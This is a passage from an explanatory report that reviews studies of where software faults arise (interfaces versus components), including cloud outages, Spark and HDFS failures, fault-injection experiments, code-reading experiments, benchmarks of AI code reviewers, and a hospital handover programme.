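| 51–100 | 70 | 25 (36%) | 12.6 |
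| 101–150 | 26 | 13 (50%) | 12.4 |
| 151–200 | 13 | 7 (54%) | 7.6 |
| Over 200 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 6.4 |

Longer modules were more likely to contain a fault but had fewer faults per line. The lowest density, 6.4, is based on only three modules, so the comparison with modules of 151 to 200 lines is more reliable.

Basili and Perricone find it most plausible that interface faults are spread evenly across modules, whatever their size. A short module would then have about as many as a long one, in fewer lines. If the 87 interface faults were spread evenly over the 370 modules, each module would have about 0.24. That would add 9.4 faults per thousand lines to a module of 25 lines and 1.3 to a module of 175 lines. The difference of about 8 is close to the observed difference between 16.0 and 7.6, but Basili and Perricone did not report how the interface faults were distributed. They also suggest that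 programmers may have taken more care over long modules, or that long modules still contained undetected faults because the tests hadn't exercised every path through them.

Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in Ada projects, counting a fault once for every component it affected. Counted this way, components of up to 25 statements had 22.6 defects per thousand statements, and larger ones had 10.9. Interface faults made up a smaller share of all faults in these projects, and an even spread of them across components would explain only about half of this difference. Components reused without change had almost the same defect density whether they were small (2.3) or large (2.0).

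In *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (2000), El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues argue that the pattern is an artefact of how fault density is calculated. Density is the number of faults divided by size, so plotting it against size puts size on both axes. If every module had one fault, a 20-line module would have 50 faults per thousand lines and a 200-line module would have 5, even though short modules would be no more likely to be faulty than long ones.

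They quote a formula for the correlation between density and size when the number of faults and the size of a module are unrelated:

*r* ≈ −*μ*₁*σ*₂ / √(*μ*₁²*σ*₂² + *μ*₂²*σ*₁²)

Here *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the number of faults, and *μ*₂ and *σ*₂ are those of size. If both vary equally relative to their means, the correlation is about −0.71. A researcher could therefore find a strong negative relationship between density and size even if size had no effect on the number of faults.

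Selecting only the modules with faults makes the problem worse. Among these, Basili and Perricone report 65.0 faults per thousand lines for the shortest modules and 9.7 for the longest. But a 50-line module with a single fault already has 20 faults per thousand lines, so the short modules in this group could not have had a low density.

The decline in the table is informative despite the objection. Density would be the same in every row if faults rose in proportion to size, so the decline shows that the number of faults the programmers found rose more slowly than size. Either a fixed number of interface faults per module or poor testing of long modules would produce this pattern, and density figures alone cannot show which one did. The figures are also a poor reason to prefer large modules. Merging two modules removes the interface between them, but the faults there may remain, because the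 programmer can make the same wrong assumption inside the larger module.

Some researchers had also proposed an ideal size, above which fault density rises again. El-Emam and colleagues tested for such a threshold in three object-oriented systems, using four measures of size, and found none.

### Comparing the shares

People wrote all of these programs before the end of the 1990s, so the counts are only indirect evidence about code that AI models write. Changes in programming since then could raise or lower the share of faults that occur at interfaces. Modern compilers and other automatic checks can reject many mismatched calls before anyone records a fault, but programs also depend on more outside libraries and services, and so have more interfaces.

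An average of these shares would be meaningless because their definitions and counting periods differ too much. The table includes Endres's figure for comparison, although that figure covers misunderstood specifications rather than interface faults.

| Study | What the share covers | Counting period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endres | Misunderstood functional specifications of modules | Internal testing | 46% |
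| Basili and Perricone | Faults involving structures outside the module that it uses | Coding to maintenance | 39% |
| Perry and Evangelist | Same definition as Basili and Perricone | Development and later evolution | 68% |
| Perry and Stieg | All design and coding faults except six implementation types | Testing of one release | 49% by count, 56% by effort to fix |
| Recount of Perry and Stieg's data | As above, without the doubtful types | Testing of one release | 36% by count, 41% by effort to fix |
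| Thomas and colleagues | Faults that developers reported as internal or external interface errors | Unit to acceptance testing | 17.5% overall, 12.1% to 31.2% by origin of component |

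## Failures found late or in running systems

The counts from NASA and AT&T mostly cover faults that developers found before release, but the faults that matter most to users are those that get past the checks. If component checks remove component faults and miss interface faults, interface faults should make up most of those that remain, as in the invented project where their share rose from 20 to 56 percent. Studies of late failures only partly support this. Some describe failures in which each system worked as specified. Others describe missing logic and careless error handling, much of which someone reading a single component could have caught.

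### Cloud outages between correct systems

Tang and colleagues looked for interface failures in which two systems each meet their own specification but don't work together correctly. They read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones from Google Cloud, 20 from Microsoft Azure, and all 15 that Amazon Web Services had published. They judged 11 of the 55 (20 percent) to be failures of this kind. These 11 lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and 8 also disrupted outside services that depended on the failed one.

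The 20 percent figure is rough. Even if the 55 incidents were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 32 percent. Cloud providers usually publish only their most severe incidents, and the share among minor ones could be higher or lower. Tang and colleagues also found no explanation of the causes at the level of source code, and only 4 of the 11 reports mentioned a code fix related to the interaction. An engineer with access to the code might find that one of the systems had broken its own specification, as NASA's board did with the Mars Climate Orbiter, and that incident would no longer count.

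The other 44 incidents also can't be assumed to be component failures, because the definition excludes interface faults between components of a single system and dependency failures, in which one system simply goes down. A broader definition would raise the share, but the reports don't show by how much.

### What the 37 percent measures

Tang and colleagues also give a figure of 37 percent for open-source systems, but it is a share of issues preselected as possibly cross-system, not of all failures. The issues come from an older dataset, the Cloud Bug Study, whose compilers had labelled those that might involve more than one system. Tang and colleagues applied their own criteria for severity and origin to the labelled issues, which left 105. Of these, 39 (37 percent) were cross-system interaction failures, 15 were dependency failures, and 51 were not cross-system issues.

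Their own sample has a similar denominator. They searched the issue databases of seven widely used data systems, including Spark, HDFS, Flink and YARN, for issues that named at least two of the systems in the title or summary. They kept the 1,428 resolved issues that were of at least "major" severity and had come up in use rather than in testing. Of a random 360 that they inspected, 120 (33 percent) were cross-system interaction failures and 26 were dependency failures. The sample excludes issues that name only one system, so neither the 33 nor the 37 percent is comparable with the interface shares from NASA and AT&T.

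The 120 cases are better evidence about what systems disagree on. In 61 of them (51 percent), the systems disagreed about data that one passed to another. Another 39 (32 percent) concerned configuration or monitoring, and only 20 (17 percent) concerned control, such as scheduling and resource allocation. Control accounted for 69 percent of the Cloud Bug Study's issues, which date from 2011 to 2013. Tang and colleagues attribute the change to newer designs that separate control from data, and to the growing variety of data stores that each system must support.

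Most of the data failures (50 of 61) had to do with descriptions of the data, such as names, column types and file properties. Tables caused 35 of the failures, while the simplest format, pairs of a key and a value, caused none. These are counts and not fault rates, and tables may partly owe their bad record to heavy use. But tables do give two systems a great deal to agree on: to read Hive's tables, Spark needs 45 different routines for converting objects. (Hive is a system for storing and querying large tables.)

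Configuration failures could be just as hard to detect from within one system. In 18 of the 30 configuration cases, the operator had written a setting correctly, but it was lost or overwritten on its way to the other system. The remaining nine cases in this group involved monitoring. In one, Spark reported success for jobs that had failed on YARN.

### A file with a size of −1

Two reasonable decisions combined to cause the failure between Spark and HDFS. HDFS uses −1 as the size of a compressed file, but Spark requires a size of zero or more. A reviewer who read only Spark's code would probably have approved the requirement, since a negative size looks like corrupted data.

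Spark's developers fixed the failure by changing "length >= 0" to "length >= -1". Spark could then process compressed files, but the size field in HDFS still had two meanings, and any other program that reads it can run into the same problem.

Developers merged code fixes for 115 of the failures. Of these fixes, 46 improved a check or error handling without changing the interaction between the systems. All but one of the fixes were in the system that made the request. Its developers had more reason to act, and a change to the answering system might have broken other programs. A fault log organized by place of repair would therefore list nearly all of these failures as faults in the requesting system.

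Tang and colleagues found that 68 of the 115 fixes were in "connectors", modules dedicated to dealing with another system, although these make up less than 5 percent of the code. This considerably narrows the search for cross-system failures. It does not show that connectors have more faults per line than the rest of the program, because the sample contains only cross-system failures, which one would expect to repair in the connectors.

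### Testing Spark and Hive together

Only 6 percent of Spark's integration tests involved the other systems it depends on, and those tests used one version of each, which might not be the version an operator runs.

Tang and colleagues ran a simple test on Spark and Hive, the pair with the most failures in their sample. They wrote data through one interface and read it back through the same interface or a different one, using two Spark interfaces and one Hive interface. The inputs were 422 values, 210 valid and 212 invalid. Valid data should come back unchanged, invalid data should be rejected or corrected with a warning, and the result should be the same whichever interface or storage format the data passed through. These checks don't require the tester to work out a right answer in advance.

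The test exposed 15 discrepancies. In one case, Spark could not read back small integers it had written, because the storage format had converted them to a larger type and the code for converting them back was missing. In another, a decimal number with too many digits raised an error through one of Spark's interfaces and became an empty value through the other. The researchers reported 13 of the discrepancies. Developers acknowledged nine and confirmed two as bugs. They pointed out that custom settings could resolve many of the others, but this is demanding because one of Spark's interfaces alone has more than 350 settings.

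A simple test still found 15 discrepancies between Spark and Hive, even though both systems were mature and users had already reported, and developers had already fixed, many failures between them. It is less clear how much harm the discrepancies would have done, since they came from constructed inputs. The researchers tested no other pair of systems.

### Missing logic in aircraft software

An older study of late errors classified few of them as interface faults. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) examined 200 errors in the operational software of two military aircraft projects, 100 from each. The larger project had half a million instructions and up to 150 programmers, and the smaller had about 100,000 instructions and 30 programmers. Glass wanted errors that had survived until the software was in use, and used the most recent error reports from each project as an approximation.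 He derived his categories from the reports instead of using an existing list.

The largest category was omitted logic, or code that should have been there but was not. Glass calls these errors the predominant kind, but he put only 60 of the 200 errors (30 percent) in this category. An error could belong to several categories, and he notes that three others are always or nearly always special cases of omitted logic: failing to reset data (23), IF statements with too few conditions (11) and failing to initialise data (5). Including those 39 errors would give a total between 60 and 99, or up to just under half, depending on how many were already among the 60. "Interface mismatch" and "parameter mismatch" appear only in a list of minor categories with at most four errors each.

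Glass's categories describe what was wrong with the code, not what the programmer failed to take into account, so this is weaker evidence for component faults than it appears. His example of omitted logic is a variable that one path through the program changes and fails to restore before another path needs it. If the two paths are in different modules, the programmer has left out something that another module relies on, which Basili and Perricone would have called an interface fault. More than a third of the interface faults they counted were omissions. Glass blames the difficulty of keeping track of how data and logic are related in a large program.

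The same question applies to some smaller categories. Six errors occurred because one process changed shared data at a time that another was not written to handle. Another 16 were documentation errors. Glass's example is a manual that gives the unit for an input as inches when the program correctly uses centimetres, so a user who follows the manual will make the same kind of unit error as the Orbiter's.

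The study also cannot show that omissions are especially likely to escape early detection, because Glass did not classify the errors that the same projects found early. Omitted logic may have been just as common among them.

### Errors that programs detected and then mishandled

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 user-reported failures in five distributed data systems, including HDFS and the database HBase. They called 48 catastrophic because all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data. In 92 percent of those 48, the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing.

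Many of the mistakes were elementary. In 25 percent of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In another 8 percent, it shut down the whole system in response to a much wider range of errors than the programmer had intended, and in 2 percent, programmers had left a note such as "TODO" where the handling should have been. A further 23 percent involved system-specific mistakes that any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed. The remaining mistakes, which accounted for 34 percent of the failures, were more complicated.

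One failure took down an entire HDFS cluster. Each machine that stores data (a datanode) registers at startup with a central machine, the namenode. A datanode was supposed to exit if it had the wrong software version. But the code made it exit on any error, so when the namenode had a brief glitch, every datanode shut down.

Yuan and colleagues built a checker called Aspirator, which uses three simple rules, to test how many such mistakes a program could find by reading code. In nine distributed systems it reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the tool would have prevented more than 30 percent of the catastrophic failures. Aspirator checks components without running them together, yet it found faults with system-wide effects.

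A high share of faulty error handling among the catastrophic failures, here 92 percent, is close to what one would expect, because these systems were built to survive the failure of a part. Machines crash and disks fail all the time in a large data centre, and a problem usually becomes catastrophic only if the code that should contain it fails too. Among the other 150 failures the share was 25 percent, which makes about 41 percent for the whole sample. More strikingly, more than half of the failures with faulty error handling were catastrophic, compared with about 3 percent of the rest. But errors that the software handled correctly never led to a report, so one can't tell from the study how often error handling goes wrong.

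Whether these were interface faults again depends on the definition. The HDFS mistake was in the datanode's code, where a reviewer could have seen that it reacted to too many errors. But the error came from the namenode, and the datanode's code was based on a wrong assumption about what the namenode might send. Perry and Stieg classify all error-handling faults as interface faults, so by their definition the catastrophic failures would be overwhelmingly due to interface faults. By Tang and colleagues' definition, hardly any would be, because the error-handling code was defective and most of the examples lie within a single system.

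| Type of fault | Basili and Perricone: involves something outside the module | Perry and Stieg: one of 16 interface types | Tang and colleagues: both systems meet their specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted logic | If the missing logic concerns another module | Depends on what is missing | No |
| Mishandled error signal | If the signal comes from another module | Yes | No |
| One value with two meanings | Yes | Usually | Yes |

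The choice of check matters more in practice than the choice of label. Yuan and colleagues report that a unit test could reproduce 77 percent of their 198 failures, but this doesn't show that component checks would have been enough. The unit test they print as an example is an integration check in the terms used for the swimming-pool report, because it starts a small cluster with a master and two other servers, then simulates a loss of contact between them. Only 37 percent of the failures could occur on a single machine. Encouragingly, 98 percent needed no more than three machines, although the systems often run on hundreds or thousands.

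### Safety-related errors on Voyager and Galileo

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study covered software errors that engineers found in the Voyager and Galileo probes during integration and system testing, after component checks but before operation. It concentrated on errors that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. There were 87 of these on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, according to a later summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017).

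Lutz sorted the faults into four groups. The largest, with 52 percent of the faults on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo, was functions that were present but did not meet the requirements. Interface faults therefore made up at most 48 and 53 percent, and those remainders also included omitted operations and wrong values in conditions or limits. As in the aircraft software, omissions often involved another component, because the missing operation was frequently a check that incoming data were reasonable.

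For each fault, Lutz also asked what human error caused it and what weakness in the process made that error likely. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between a development team and others, often between programmers and systems engineers, and rarely from misunderstandings within a team. The other three groups of faults came mainly from failures to recognise or understand the requirements, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing altogether. A missing requirement is close to a decomposition fault, and it means a programmer could satisfy every written requirement and still produce unsafe software.

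Lutz recommended that projects "modularize responsibility" without also "modularizing communication". Teams should own separate parts of the software but keep talking informally about all of it, and tell one another about changes that seem to affect only their own part. Lutz also recommended defensive design, such as checking that input is valid. Spark's rejection of negative file sizes was such a check. It made the mismatch cause a crash, which is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

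In a more recent account from the same field, engineers writing in a NASA magazine (2013) traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of "a function or interface" rather than to coding errors. They concluded that "it's all about the interfaces". Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because they counted functions and interfaces together and did not show how many of the 130 causes concerned interfaces.

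### How many conditions a failure needs

Checking components together takes a lot of work because the number of possible situations multiplies. A device with 20 settings and 10 values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions have to hold at once before a failure occurs. For instance, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two.

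Researchers analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions together. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* reports that the most complicated failure in each of six studies needed between four and six conditions, though one of the studies used faults that researchers had planted.

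This means thorough testing takes far fewer tests, because each test covers many combinations. With 20 settings of 10 values each, there are 190 pairs of settings and 100 combinations of values per pair, or 19,000 in total. Every test fixes all 20 settings, so it covers 190 of these combinations. Covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and one tool did it with 180. Covering every combination of values for any four settings takes at least 10,000 tests, and about 20,000 in practice. For six settings, the minimum is a million.

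Testing pairs of factors is not always enough. On an automatic planner for a spacecraft, such tests exposed more than 80 percent of the flaws in the plans' correctness and in the search for a workable plan, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, and adds that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

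The same approach could help with systems that different teams maintain. If an operator can choose among four versions of each of seven systems, there are 16,384 possible deployments, but testers could cover every pair of versions by testing fewer than 50 of them. Each deployment would still need its own tests of the data that pass between the systems, such as the write-and-read test for Spark and Hive.

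In these studies, however, a "condition" is an input value or a setting, not a component, so the number of conditions a failure needs doesn't show how many components it involves. A failure that needs four conditions may happen entirely inside one module. The Spark and HDFS failure involved two systems, but once they were connected, any compressed file could trigger it. Kuhn and colleagues mention two famous accidents that were as easy to trigger. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost because it flew with a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4 and a numerical conversion failed. A single zero in a database field disabled the USS Yorktown, a warship.

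Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in products already on the market needed, if anything, fewer conditions to trigger them than failures in projects still under development. They had expected testing to remove the easily triggered faults and leave those that need a rare coincidence. Testing may still have that effect, since the comparison was between different kinds of software, but the result suggests that many faults survive because nobody tried a fairly ordinary situation.

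The records are also biased towards failures that need few conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions will seldom happen, and when it does, investigators may not be able to work out what caused it. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 lacked enough information to count the conditions. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that "Mandelbugs", bugs whose complexity makes them hard to locate, need more conditions on average than other bugs. Testing combinations will find them only if the test includes the indirect factors that help to trigger them, which a tester may not think of as inputs.

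Failures in distributed systems also tend to need only a few events, but the order of those events often matters. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, 90 percent of the failures needed at most three events, such as starting a service, writing a file or losing contact with a machine. Hochstein (2014), reviewing the study in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, connects this to the "small-scope hypothesis", which holds that tests with only a few entities will find most defects. He recommends running integration tests on a small number of machines, but more than one. When a failure needed several events, their order mattered 88 percent of the time. Three events can happen in six orders, and some failures also depended on what the software was doing between them. Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering combinations of values may work less well for such software, because a test can include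 all the right conditions but present them in the wrong order.

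## Experiments on how faults spread and which checks find them

Fault records show where somebody noticed or repaired a fault, but rarely how its effects got there. In an experiment, researchers can put a fault in a chosen place and trace its effects on the rest of the program. They can also give people programs with known faults and count how many each checking method finds.

### Planting bugs inside components

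Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, planted 2,957 bugs, one at a time, in three libraries that other programs call: Libxml2, which reads and writes XML files; Libbzip2, which compresses data; and SQLite, a database engine. Each bug was a small change to the source code, such as a missing function call, a missing IF or a wrong value in an assignment. The bugs belonged to 12 types that earlier research had found common in released software.

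For each bug, the researchers ran a program that used the library. They recorded everything the library wrote to memory that the program could also reach, and compared the record with one from a run without the bug. Any difference meant wrong data had crossed the boundary. They examined only the first library call that differed, because later differences might come from the program's reaction to bad data.

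| Outcome, all three libraries | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | 1,826 | 61.8% |
| Wrong data at the interface, correct final output | 443 | 15.0% |
| Wrong final output | 454 | 15.4% |
| Crash | 198 | 6.7% |
| Hang | 36 | 1.2% |

The program received wrong data but still produced the right output almost as often as it produced a wrong output. A test that checked only the final output would have passed the runs with the right output, although the same bug might do damage with a different input.

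The researchers asked whether engineers simulate such errors realistically. Engineers often need to test how a program copes with a faulty component whose source code they don't have, so they simulate errors at the component's interface. Typical tools flip a single bit, pass an extreme value or return an error code. The planted bugs did much more damage. Among those that corrupted data, fewer than 40 percent kept the corruption within eight bytes, and the median corruption was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library.

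Faked error codes were also unrealistic because they usually leave the rest of the data intact, whereas 179 of the 238 wrong return values in the experiment (75 percent) came with corrupted memory. The exceptions were all in Libxml2. Many failures involved no wrong return value. In SQLite, only 22.5 percent of failures included one, so a program that checked only return values would have missed most of them.

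### Wrong data without a warning

Natella, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, ran a larger experiment with 10,287 bugs in ten C and C++ programs of about 1,600 to 268,000 lines. They treated part of each program as the component and the rest as its user, and avoided places where ordinary tests would easily have found a bug.

Wrong data reached the interface in 31.8 percent of the runs, ranging from 12.8 percent in a game-playing program to 71.5 percent in a path-finding program. Many of the bugs had no effect outside the component, and some may not have changed its behaviour at all. Excluding these bugs raises the overall figure to 55.6 percent. In most of the remaining runs, the program crashed, hung or stopped with an error signal before the component could return anything.

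About three quarters of the runs in which a component produced wrong data at its interface had no error signal. Of all runs with wrong data, an error signal, or both, 45.8 percent had only wrong data, 16.0 percent had both, and 38.2 percent had only a signal. When both occurred, the signal usually came during the same call as the first wrong data, but in 14 percent of these cases it came more than ten calls later.

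The wrong values also tended to look plausible. Many were whole numbers slightly off from the correct value, and others were common values such as 0 or 1. Flipped bits were rare. Corrupted arrays usually had the right number of elements, but some of the elements were wrong. A count of 41 instead of 42 will pass any check of type, format or range. To catch it, the receiving program needs independent information about what the number should be, such as a total that has to match. Natella and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the data are consistent with each other, instead of relying on error signals.

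The bugs were artificial, and the programs ran nothing in parallel. The components also shared memory with the code that used them. Services that exchange messages over a network do not share memory, so a bug in one may corrupt less of another's data.

### Where a fault appears and where it began

All of these bugs were inside a component. The classification the researchers used counts two of the 12 types as interface faults, but even these were wrong arguments in calls made by the component's own code. Yet in the larger experiment, more than half of the bugs with any visible effect produced wrong data at the component's boundary. An engineer who first notices the problem in the receiving program could easily mistake it for a disagreement between the two sides. The opposite mistake is also possible. For example, a mismatch with HDFS made Spark crash inside its own code when it encountered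 a file size of −1.

The experiments measure how often a component fault leads to wrong data at an interface. That rate alone doesn't give the share of wrong interface data that comes from component faults, which also depends on how many faults of each kind there are. The invented project has 100 component faults and 25 interface faults. If 56 percent of the component faults and all of the interface faults produce wrong data at an interface, 56 of the 81 cases, or 69 percent, begin inside a component. If component checks first remove 80 of the component faults, about 11 of the remaining 36 cases, or 31 percent, begin inside a component.

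Where a fault is found is therefore weak evidence of where it began, especially if one doesn't know which checks came before. This is a bigger problem for Tang and colleagues' fault counts, which relied only on public reports of the cloud outages, than for Basili and Perricone's, which used forms from programmers who had already traced each fault to its source.

### Code reading and testing compared

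In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987), Basili and Selby asked 42 students and 32 professional programmers to look for faults in four short programs. The programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a database of references, each between 145 and 365 lines long. Together they contained 34 faults, all made by the original programmers except for some that were planted in the text formatter and the plotting routine.

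Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these descriptions into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification without seeing the code. In structural testing, they chose inputs to make every statement run, and saw the specification only afterwards, when they judged the outputs.

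The professionals found the most faults by reading, an average of 5.1 per program, compared with 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 per hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did about equally well and structural testing did worse. In the other group, the differences were not statistically significant.

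The best method depended on the type of fault. The table shows the average percentage of faults that participants found, for each of the three largest types and overall.

| Type of fault | Faults | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control flow | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| All six types | 34 | 54% | 55% | 41% |

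Reading found significantly more interface faults than either kind of testing, though it was no better than functional testing overall. The readers had the whole program and its specification, so they were doing an integration check, in the terms used for the swimming-pool report. The result therefore does not show that people can find interface faults by reviewing components in isolation.

The list program, which contained six of the 13 interface faults, illustrates the difference. A shared counter seems to hold the number of elements in the list in some of its routines and one more than that in others. For example, the routine that reports the length subtracts one from a counter that already equals the length. Someone who reads all the routines can spot the conflict, but someone who has only that routine and no contract explaining the counter can't tell that it is wrong. The program may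 also have strongly influenced the result for interface faults, since the professionals who read its code found faults unusually quickly.

Participants' test inputs made an average of 68 percent of the faults produce wrong output that they could examine, but they noticed only about 70 percent of those faults. The professionals estimated that they had found 75 percent of the faults, when they had found about 50 percent. Code readers' estimates correlated with their actual results (a correlation of 0.79), but functional testers' estimates had no relationship to theirs.

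### Whether the results held up

Later experiments have not consistently favoured reading. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment eight times at four universities, with 455 students in total, and reported the results in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*. Six of the eight runs included code reading. They found functional testing and a stricter form of structural testing equally effective, and both more effective than reading. The effectiveness of reading varied significantly from one program to another.

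However, the two experiments scored testing differently. Juristo and colleagues gave testers credit for a fault if their inputs exposed it, even if they didn't notice the wrong output, but gave readers credit only for faults they reported. Under that rule, testing would have scored higher than reading in the earlier experiment too, at about 68 percent compared with 54 percent. The newer results may therefore reflect the inputs people choose more than the faults they would report in practice.

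They also do not test the result for interface faults. Juristo and colleagues planted initialisation, control-flow, computation and wording faults, but no interface faults. The AT&T developers' preference for walk-throughs is consistent with an advantage for reading, but it was only an opinion. Basili and Selby's result is based on 13 interface faults in three small programs. It is a reason to have somebody read connected components together, but it gives little idea of how many faults this would find in a large system.

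### AI reviewers and faults that span files

AI models can read much more code in an hour than the participants in these experiments could. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models find security vulnerabilities that span several files. Their benchmark has 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Each vulnerability lets an attacker's input reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without proper protection. The input's path crosses files in 62 cases and stays within one file in the other 46.

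The reviewers included Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model using the security-review command of the company's coding tool, and Snyk Code, a conventional program that analyses code with fixed rules.

| Reviewer | Found within one file | Found across files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 46 (70%) | 53 of 62 (85%) |
| Snyk Code | 40 of 46 (87%) | 49 of 62 (79%) |

The model did better on vulnerabilities that crossed files, and lenient scoring does not explain this. For longer paths, reviewers had to locate both the attacker's input and the dangerous operation to within two lines. That rule applied to 61 of the 62 vulnerabilities that crossed files and 29 of the 46 that did not.

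The model's instructions caused most of its misses within single files. The security-review command tells the model not to report one class of vulnerability and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. The model found 9 of the 20 vulnerabilities in these classes with this command, and 16 when the researchers replaced it with a general request for a security audit. A reviewer's poor score on one kind of fault may therefore result from its instructions rather than an inability to detect the fault.

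Tal and colleagues all work for Snyk, the company that makes Snyk Code, and they used an AI coding assistant to plant many of the vulnerabilities. Each reviewer also checked each application only once. More importantly, a vulnerability that crosses files is not always an interface fault, because the only mistake may be a missing check in one file. The results show that a model can follow data across files, which is necessary for finding many interface faults, but they don't show how well it detects conflicting assumptions between components.

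Results for ordinary bugs are less encouraging, but they provide little evidence about interfaces. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers 174 code changes from Python projects that had each introduced a known bug. The best reviewers, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. These were no longer OpenAI's newest models, so current reviewers may well do better.

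The benchmark leaves out many of the bugs most relevant here. Pereira and colleagues used a model to discard bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the code alone, and kept only those they could trace to a single earlier change. Of the 174 that remained, 83 percent were errors of logical structure, so at most 30 can be interface and integration errors. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, offers some direct evidence. It describes all four of its AI reviewers as effective at finding interface, integration and system defects, though less so when they reviewed the code in a single pass.

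Access to more code can also lead to false alarms. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes how reviewers that follow long chains of function calls can be distracted by irrelevant code and report bugs they have not confirmed. A developer then has to trace the same chain to check whether the bug is real.

Giving reviewers more code doesn't help if the information they need isn't written down. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. The reviewers had access to the project's whole repository, but the best one raised only 3.9 percent of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. For source code, the paper cites detection rates of 20 to 77 percent for single tools, depending on the benchmark. The AI reviewers did relatively well on outdated instructions, finding 6 to 7 percent of the problems,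 probably because they could compare the instructions with the current code. They mostly missed problems that required background knowledge developers had never recorded.

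## Handovers between people and teams

Knowledge that nobody writes down or passes on is also a hazard in hospitals, where one doctor takes over another's patients at every change of shift. A night doctor may choose the right treatment for a child based on the information available and still cause harm because the day doctor never mentioned an allergy. Hospitals can change how doctors hand over patients and then count the errors, so they are a good place to test whether improving an interface reduces harm.

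### A structured handover in nine hospitals

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers trained residents (doctors in specialist training) to hand over each patient in a fixed order, using the mnemonic I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The first four steps work like a contract because they fix what the outgoing doctor must supply. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back, which serves as a small integration check.

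Residents handed over every patient in writing and in person. Their training included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer module. Senior doctors watched handovers and gave feedback.

The researchers counted errors for six months, gave each hospital six months to introduce the programme, and then counted for another six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched the medical records for suspected errors and collected reports from staff. Two doctors who did not know which period an incident came from then judged whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

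Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, or injuries due to an error, fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. All 14 items that the researchers looked for in written and spoken handovers became more common, yet a spoken handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

If better handovers caused the whole fall in errors, they could have prevented at least 23 percent of the original errors. The researchers sorted errors by type of care, not by whether they arose at a handover, so this figure is not an interface share like those from the software projects.

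| Type of error | Before, per 100 admissions | After, per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Other and multifactorial | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Treatment other than medication or procedures | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Procedures | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Medical history and physical examination | 0.8 | 0 |
| Falls and infections caught in hospital | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Medication errors made up about half of the total and did not change significantly. The largest fall was in a mixed category that is hard to interpret. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to zero, which seems too large a drop to be due to handovers alone. The researchers may have sorted some errors differently in the second period.

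### What the before-and-after design leaves open

No hospital in the study kept its old handovers for comparison, so the fall could partly reflect something else that changed over the same year. The hospitals started in three waves, which makes a single outside event less likely to explain it. Starmer and colleagues also point out that the rate of unpreventable adverse events hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), as one would expect if the programme worked by preventing errors. But there were only about 150 such events in each period, too few to rule out a fall of a fifth.

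The nurses knew which period they were working in. The two doctors did not, but they could judge only the incidents the nurses passed on to them. A nurse who expected fewer errors after the training might have searched a little less hard.

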